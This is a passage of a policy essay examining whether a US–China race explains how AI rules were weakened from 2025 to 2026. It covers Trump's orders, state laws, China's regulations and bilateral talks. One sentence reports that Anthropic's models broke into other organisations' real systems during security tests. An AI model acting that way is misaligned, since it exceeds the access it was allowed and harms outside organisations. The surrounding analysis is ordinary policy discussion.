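President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) justifies the list with complaints about diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, and gives no separate reason for including the AI order.

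Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told officials to find everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or cancel whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where that would take time, agencies were to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime, which amounts to not enforcing a rule while preparing to repeal it.

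The order does not mention China. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and said they would "threaten American technological leadership". That is close to premise 4, that rules reduce a country's lead. But the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, where it accused Biden of imposing left-wing ideas on AI and offered free speech as the alternative.

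The repeal could not have saved much time. Alexander estimated that similar state laws would add about 1 percent to training costs, which would delay progress by a few days at most. The repeal also ended the government's right to see the results of companies' safety tests, although OpenAI and Anthropic kept sharing models with government testers under voluntary agreements.

### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

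On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (The Hill, *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*, 2025) and said the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors, which would be a reason to distrust such rules even if the United States had no foreign rival.

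Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists Vance's four aims: making American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive rules, removing ideological bias, and helping workers. The speech did not change any American rules. It was partly a rebuke to European governments, whose laws also apply to American companies. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 countries supported.

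Vance came closer to the racing argument in May 2025, when Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans subject to Chinese AI. As in the stag hunt, his answer depended on what he expected China to do.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by claiming that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes the plan's stated goal of removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

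Much of the plan concerns data centres, exports and government use of AI, but two parts bear directly on rules. Agencies were to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend federal money, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was to reconsider past cases that might burden AI companies. In December 2025, the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled a 2024 settlement with a small company called Rytr. The settlement had barred Rytr from selling an AI service for writing customer reviews, a product that has little to do with who builds human-level AI first. In cancelling it, the commission also said the original case had been legally weak.

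The plan also called for government tests of whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and nuclear weapons. It proposed that federally funded research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. The same month, Trump issued an order against "woke AI" that limited federal agencies to buying language models that met its standards of truthfulness and neutrality. This new requirement for AI companies served a goal other than speed.

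### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

With no federal law on advanced AI, most new American AI rules were coming from the states. Congress can block such rules through federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all AI rules for ten years.

The 215 to 214 House vote is weak evidence of what members thought of AI, because the moratorium on state AI regulation was a small part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against the bill if she had. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, late changes to the text exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

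The ban defined AI so broadly that it would have covered laws on facial recognition and on the use of AI in hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The article counted roughly 1,000 state and local AI bills, passed or pending. Few of them could have slowed a laboratory trying to build human-level AI. They could have slowed the spread of AI through the economy, which matters more if Ding is right about how countries gain power from technology.

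Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the ban's supporters in the Senate, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove the ban would "surrender the race for AI to China". If the United States lost, he said, China would have "the dominant economic position for the next generation". This claim is about wealth and is much weaker than Bostrom's claim about a decisive strategic advantage. Cruz also predicted that Democratic states would force political views on AI systems, and he credited light regulation in the 1990s for the success of American internet companies over European ones.

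Cruz also said, in a later remark recorded by PolitiQuote's *There is no way for AI to develop reasonably*, that the country could not beat China with "50 contradictory standards in 50 states". Obeying many different state laws can raise costs, but Congress could also solve that problem with a single strict national standard. This ban offered no federal safety rules in place of the state ones.

Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. It included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell's office. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against using AI to imitate musicians.

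Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on a weaker version. Under the text in the Congressional Record (2025), it would have lasted five years and applied only to states that accepted certain federal funds. It exempted general laws, such as those on child safety and the use of people's voices, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then backed out, and Cruz withdrew the compromise, telling the Senate that "Communist China" had "hated the deal". He offered no evidence that China had taken a position. Brown and O'Brien (2025) point out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left the Republican governors off his list of opponents.

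Blackburn answered that Congress had failed to pass laws on new technology and that the states had passed them instead. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the ban's unpopularity, because it had seemed likely to survive only hours earlier, and Cruz himself voted to remove it once he had given up. Still, he had argued forcefully that the ban was needed to win the race, and he could not hold a majority for it in a Senate his own party controlled.

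### Trump's order against state laws

Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws that autumn, during work on the annual defence bill. A draft executive order against those laws leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress considered the ban, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Congress again declined to pass one, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

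In it he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He then gave three objections to state laws:

- Fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups.
- Some states were making companies build "ideological bias" into their models. His example was a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.
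- Some laws regulate business outside the state that passed them.

None of the three depends on China. Trump could have made them all if the United States had no rival.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used his to put pressure on the states. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list would lose some federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that promised to stop enforcing such laws.

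The order also called for a list of laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment's free-speech protections. That list could include the main safety laws in California and New York, because they mostly require disclosure. Trump asked his advisers to propose a federal law overriding state rules, except those on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI. He did not exempt rules on catastrophic risks.

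Opponents dispute how much of this is legal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to preempt state laws since that month. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unlike the 2025 ban, the bill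 would replace the blocked state duties with federal ones. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* noted that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October.

### What California and New York passed

Trump's threats did not stop California and New York from going ahead with their AI laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, three months after the Senate vote. The law gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. It also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. The act gives developers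 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027.

California and New York had nevertheless weakened their original proposals. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and could have made them liable for disasters. He objected that the bill covered models based on their cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. Hochul agreed to sign the RAISE Act only after cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. She wanted New York's law to resemble California's.

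In August 2025, Colorado postponed the start of its AI anti-discrimination law from February to June 2026, after businesses complained about the cost and difficulty of complying. States, too, delay and weaken AI rules for ordinary reasons such as business costs and the wish to match a neighbour's law. California has more to gain than any other state from keeping American AI companies ahead, but it still passed the country's first law aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models.

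Congress has also passed some rules. In May 2025, three days before the House approved its ban on state AI laws, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House had passed the bill 409 to 2. Hardly anyone argued that it would help China, probably because it placed almost no burden on companies developing advanced models.

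### The testing order of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an urgent meeting. *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some of Trump's allies then looked for ways to give trusted security experts such tools first. In May the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, announced agreements to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to California Insider's *Trump postpones executive order on AI*.

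The White House drafted an order to build on these agreements. Developers could ask the government whether a new model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", then give officials up to 90 days to examine it before other trusted partners got access. The draft made all of this voluntary and stated that it did not authorise any licensing scheme. Trump called off the signing on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony, because he feared the order could weaken the American lead over China.

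*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives a fuller account of why the signing was postponed. It says that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow American companies and hand China the lead. This is premise 4 applied to a rule that did not exist yet. But another source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) cites some sources who mentioned that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

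Trump also faced pressure to regulate AI. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his movement had asked him to make testing of advanced models compulsory. Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

On June 2, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the government 30 days with each model, down from 90 in the May draft. CIO Dive reported that technology executives and some of Trump's advisers had considered 90 days too long. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR found only one other notable difference from the May draft.

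In his AI executive order, Trump attributed American leadership to talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He kept the clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) concluded that the administration wanted to see what advanced models could do without having to approve them.

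The shorter window let a participating company start selling its model up to 60 days sooner. It saved no research time, because a company could use its own model throughout the review. A company in a hurry could also decline to take part. The race with China was therefore a poor reason to insist on 30 days instead of 90. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a long review puts participating companies at a disadvantage, since they release their models later than companies that decline, but they think the disadvantage is worth accepting.

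Still, the order was a step towards oversight compared with January 2025, when Trump, on his first day back in office, ended a requirement that companies share safety test results. Sixteen months later he was asking them to hand over the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that some of the order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's, though the focus has moved from safety to security. It also warns that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers stay out or 30 days is too short. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable.

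The administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The suspension of Anthropic's models under export controls lasted several weeks, longer than any interruption SB 53 requires. A government that is racing could still do this, since export controls are meant to keep powerful technology from rivals. But it shows that officials who reject licensing in principle will make a leading American company suspend a model that alarms them.

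### Autumn 2026 and the next Congress

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). The next day he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Sacks told the heads of AI companies that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but he did not address the competition between them. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted Congress to act at once to slow development, while Speaker Mike Johnson proposed one big meeting with the industry.

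Trump then became somewhat more open to AI rules. In October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

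These remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means voluntary schemes, like the June order and the accord that six companies signed in September. On that reading, Trump's view of binding rules has hardly changed, although he takes the dangers more seriously than he did. A task force might eventually recommend binding rules, but creating the task force imposes no duties on developers.

The strongest proposals in Congress directly contradict the racing argument. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected that the list of traits would make some of today's AI illegal. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban,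 on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That process could turn a short lead into a decisive one, but a national law would stop it only in the United States.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, without ending the patchwork of state laws. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a strict law would need many Republican votes. A ban on state AI laws also looks less likely to pass, given how quickly House Democrats rejected the June draft. Committees can investigate companies and question officials without the president's consent, so tougher oversight is easier to achieve than a federal standard.

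### Delay, weakening, non-enforcement and blocking

The table sorts the six main federal attempts to loosen or prevent AI rules since January 2025. It leaves out speeches, which changed no rules, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would both block state laws and impose new federal duties.

| Episode | Kind | Effect | Reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025 | Weakening | Ended the duty to report safety tests | Burden on companies, American leadership, ideological bias |
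| Ban on state laws, May to July 2025 | Blocking others' rules | None, because the Senate removed it | Race with China, patchwork, political bias |
| Review of FTC cases, from July 2025 | Non-enforcement | Cancelled at least one settlement | Burden on companies, winning the race |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Blocking others' rules | Threatened states with lawsuits and lost grants | Race with adversaries, patchwork, political bias, interstate commerce |
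| Cancelled signing, May 2026 | Delay | Held up a voluntary scheme for 12 days | Lead over China |
| Shorter review period, June 2026 | Weakening | Cut voluntary government access from 90 days to 30 | Burden on companies, American dominance |

Officials spoke of winning, leading or dominance in all six cases, but named China or "adversaries" as a reason in only three. They complained about the cost or burden of rules in five cases, counting the two complaints about a patchwork of state laws, and about political bias or threats to free speech in three. Trump publicly gave the race as his only reason just once, when he cancelled the May signing.

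The repeal of Biden's order did the most to loosen binding safety rules, and Trump did not mention China in either of the orders that carried it out. Officials cited the race with a rival to justify three other attempts to weaken or delay AI rules. One failed in the Senate, one left the state laws in force unless a court or Congress overturns them, and one delayed a voluntary scheme by less than two weeks.

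## China's rules, its aims and its offers to cooperate

When Vice President Vance said the United States might be unable to pause AI because China might not pause too, he was relying on premise 1, that a rival is trying to build human-level AI. A weak version of that premise is true, because several Chinese companies say they are trying. The stronger version is that the Chinese state is directing a race to get there first. If the racing argument is right, such a state would avoid rules that slow its own developers.

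### What Chinese companies and officials say they want

In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud computing conference that AGI was certain to arrive and would be only a starting point toward the final goal of superintelligence. He described three stages: AI that reasons with what it has learned from people, AI that uses tools to act for them, and AI that improves itself. The third is close to Good's intelligence explosion. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also named AGI as his company's aim.

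That February, Alibaba had said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the 2025 financial year alone. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict huge demand for it. He was not speaking for the government.

China's official plans focus more on using AI than on reaching a particular level of it first. In 2017, however, the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, so the instruction is weak evidence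 of a race to human-level AI.

The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 sets clearer targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. Ministers reviewed the programme in October 2026 and wanted to "drive technological innovation through practical applications", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026). They also asked for better algorithms, more computing power and electricity, and stronger risk assessment. If Ding is right that countries gain power by adopting technology widely, the programme is a serious plan for making China more powerful, but China can follow it without being the first to build AGI.

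China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 also covers both AI development and safety. Premier Li Qiang called for huge computing clusters in a speech as the plan was released, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). In Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentator found the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose companies had made seven of the world's 28 highest-scoring language models. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reports that the plan was the first Five-Year Plan to cover AI safety.

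### Analysts who see a race and analysts who do not

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, said China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University have argued for years that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, including AI modelled on the brain, and that Americans who watch only its language models will miss some of them. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States. That suggests officials regard these people's knowledge as a strategic asset, though a government could see it that way without trying to reach AGI first.

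Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that all the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no links to the military. This point is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI and Anthropic are civilian companies too, and a government can take over civilian technology when it wants to. Triolo is more persuasive when he warns that American talk of a race could help start one. He thinks officials in Beijing know about the American belief in a decisive strategic advantage but have probably not thought through its implications.

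According to Tech Jack Solutions, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China's strategy centres on using AI and robots to raise productivity, from factories to hospitals. Rendall and colleagues likewise doubted that China was determined to race.

China's chip purchases are also evidence against a sprint to AGI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best American chip they could buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that he thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in chips. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within two or three years would want every chip it could get. It makes more sense to give up computing power now for independence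 later if the government expects a long contest. Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy and so had reasons to play down Chinese demand, but China's wish for its own chips is well established.

Chinese developers also release most of their best models for anyone to download, which a state racing for sole possession of AGI would be unlikely to allow. China's government could still be running a secret project, or could decide to race once AI is clearly speeding up AI development. The public evidence supports the weak version of premise 1 much better than the strong one.

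### What China requires of AI companies

If avoiding AI rules is a sign of racing, China does not appear to be racing. It has had binding national rules on AI since 2022, while the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law.

| Rule | In force from | Main duties | What it can delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that could sway public opinion | Very little |
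| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Mark AI-made media that could mislead people | Very little |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a service that could sway public opinion | Public launch |
| Labelling | September 2025 | Label AI-made content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data | Very little |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | January 2026 | Few direct duties on companies | Nothing so far |

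The generative AI rule is the most demanding, and it is stricter than anything in California or New York in one way, because regulators can keep a chatbot off the market. A company first tests its own model for 31 kinds of risk under a 2024 technical standard, drawing sample questions from a bank of at least 2,000. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a second set that it ought to answer, so a company cannot pass by making a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. Under the standard, developers also should not collect training data from a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

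China's AI rules are mostly about controlling content. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), by two American analysts, argues that Chinese officials have so far understood model safety mainly as regime security. It points to a safety benchmark from a government think tank that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and history. But some of the rules protect ordinary users, for instance by keeping unsuitable material from children.

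The rule applies only to services for the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a model and use it to help build the next one without asking permission. Registration therefore delays sales but not research. Baidu lost business while it waited to launch ERNIE Bot, and filtering data takes work, but neither delays research as Amodei's waiting period would.

Labelling burdens developers even less, because they can add what the rules require after training a model. A visible label might be a line of text, a spoken notice or a mark on a picture, and the hidden one identifies the company that provided the service. Social media platforms have to look for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider then keeps a record for at least six months.

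China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add an article on AI that promises state support for basic research, Xinhua (2025) reported. The draft also included better ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to Business Standard. These provisions are instructions to the government more than to companies, and they matter only if regulators use them to write detailed rules. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for AI companions. Apps would remind people to take a break after two hours, and a human would take over if a user threatened suicide.

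China's official thinking about AI risk covers more than its binding rules do. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, considers the risk of people losing control of AI, but companies can ignore its advice without breaking a law.

China has AI rules, so if it is racing, the simple prediction that racing states avoid such rules is wrong. China still fits a narrower prediction, that racing states avoid rules that would noticeably slow their most advanced research, since it has no such rule. Its record is stronger evidence against the claim that any serious regulation makes a country lose the race. Chinese companies need approval to launch a chatbot at home, yet they have stayed within months of American ones, and a shortage of chips has probably held them back more than the approvals have.

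### Rules that China softened or put off

The first draft of the generative AI rule, released in April 2023, was much stricter than the final version. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate and that their models' output was true, which no developer of language models could have done. If a model produced banned content, the company would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. The draft also covered research and development of products for the public. The final version, published that July, required developers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline, and exempted research that did not lead to a public service.

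The final text lists the healthy development of generative AI as one of its purposes. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offer a fuller explanation. They argue that China's leaders tighten control over technology when they feel confident about its progress and the economy, and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. In 2023 the economy was weak, an earlier crackdown on technology companies had frightened investors, and ChatGPT had shown how far behind China was. On this account, the American lead contributed to weaker rules, which gives some support to racing as an explanation. But officials would have had good reason to reassure investors even without that lead.

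China has also put off a general AI law. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 included sending a draft to the legislature, but its 2025 plan did not, as the law professor Zhang Linghan pointed out in a commentary quoted by the newsletter Geopolitechs. But the legislature's 2025 plan still listed an AI law for preliminary study, according to BABL AI's *China’s National People’s Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development*. As that title suggests, supporters presented the law as a way to make China an AI power, so passing it would not necessarily have meant stricter rules.

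One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of the new Five-Year Plan, says China habitually delays broad rules. The state often tolerates uncertainty until problems become obvious and politically important, as it did while its internet companies were growing, and it has treated generative AI the same way. This approach can end in sudden crackdowns. Dropping the draft may have been a deliberate delay, but on this account it had more to do with how China regulates new industries than with a foreign rival.

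The law returned to the agenda in May 2026, when the State Council planned to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). China's economic planning agency promised progress in July and again in November, when Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) noted that there was still no single national AI law. The timing fits Singer and Sheehan's pattern, because Chinese models had become much more competitive by then. But under the racing argument, a country that has nearly caught up should be especially reluctant to slow down. A promise to legislate faster is easy to make, however, and a law written by an economic planning agency may mostly promote the industry.

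### China's bid to lead, and how Americans see it

China has offered other countries a series of plans for governing AI: a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a programme in 2024 to help poorer countries use AI, and an action plan in July 2025. That month Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. A year later, in *Who should regulate global AI?* for the American broadcaster NPR, Ruwitch (2026) described China as making a big play for leadership.

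Wong and Fedasiuk see this diplomacy as another way to compete. If developing countries adopt Chinese standards for AI, Chinese companies can sell there easily, while American companies face extra costs and political dilemmas, such as whether to build models that follow Chinese rules on content. Cheap Chinese models that anyone can download help spread those standards. Wong and Fedasiuk suspect that China's contribution to cooperation has been more symbolic than substantive, but think it still earns goodwill. They want the United States to take part in international bodies and shape the rules, instead of treating every such body as a threat to its sovereignty.

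The Chinese government makes nearly the same accusation against the United States. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Guo and Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University. Xin said governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries.

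Global Times quotes no critics of China's own policy, but Xin has a point about incentives. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that is behind can have good reason to race even when the leader should pause. An agreement that froze the present gap would suit the United States far better than China. The American complaint is also reasonable, because China would benefit from rules that spread its technology. A proposal can serve the country that makes it and still reduce the danger, so knowing either side's motives is not enough to decide whether its offers are worth accepting.

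### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the Washington meeting, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). In Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". Trump prefers "Super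 Intelligence" as a term for AI in general, so the American text is not a promise to discuss superintelligence in particular. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

The incident channel could be useful soon. Anthropic had disclosed that month that its models broke into other organisations' real systems four times during security tests. If an American model did that to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. The channel would reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding, but it would not slow AI development.

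Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he hoped the two countries would set up a channel to notify each other of risks and would compare their methods of testing models, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV (2026). Shared methods could eventually help each side judge how advanced and how safe the other's AI is. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

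According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi both favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day, saying both leaders accepted that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. It would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer cannot see whether an officer or a program chose a target.

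Everything the two countries agreed on in 2026 concerns how they use AI or talk about it. Neither promised to train a model more slowly, delay a release or accept an inspection. Even governments racing as hard as they could might have agreed to the same terms. The meetings show that Xi is willing to discuss the subject, and he said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

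### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to set common standards without waiting for the United States and China. On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies. On either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent joined the discussion.

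The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, even during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agreed to work on a common way of classifying and reporting serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limit on acceptable risk.

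Trump's general dislike of regulation and his administration's distrust of international bodies are more likely reasons for the American refusal than the race to build human-level AI. The declaration is not binding, three of the leading American AI companies signed it, and most of its promises would delay them by days at most. China's absence is harder to interpret, because China has supported similar aims elsewhere. It may prefer to work through the United Nations, where it has many allies among developing countries, rather than sign a declaration drafted in Paris.

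Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, he urged countries to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on minimum standards for the most advanced systems and on common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The Secretary-General cannot impose such a framework, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

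## Strategy, lobbying or economic policy: why governments hold back

Officials who cite China as a reason for weakening a rule may believe it, or they may be using the argument that wins the most votes. We cannot tell which from their speeches alone, but looking at their other decisions can help. Governments that weaken rules mainly because of the race to human-level AI should behave differently from those that mostly want to please business, raise growth or shrink the state.

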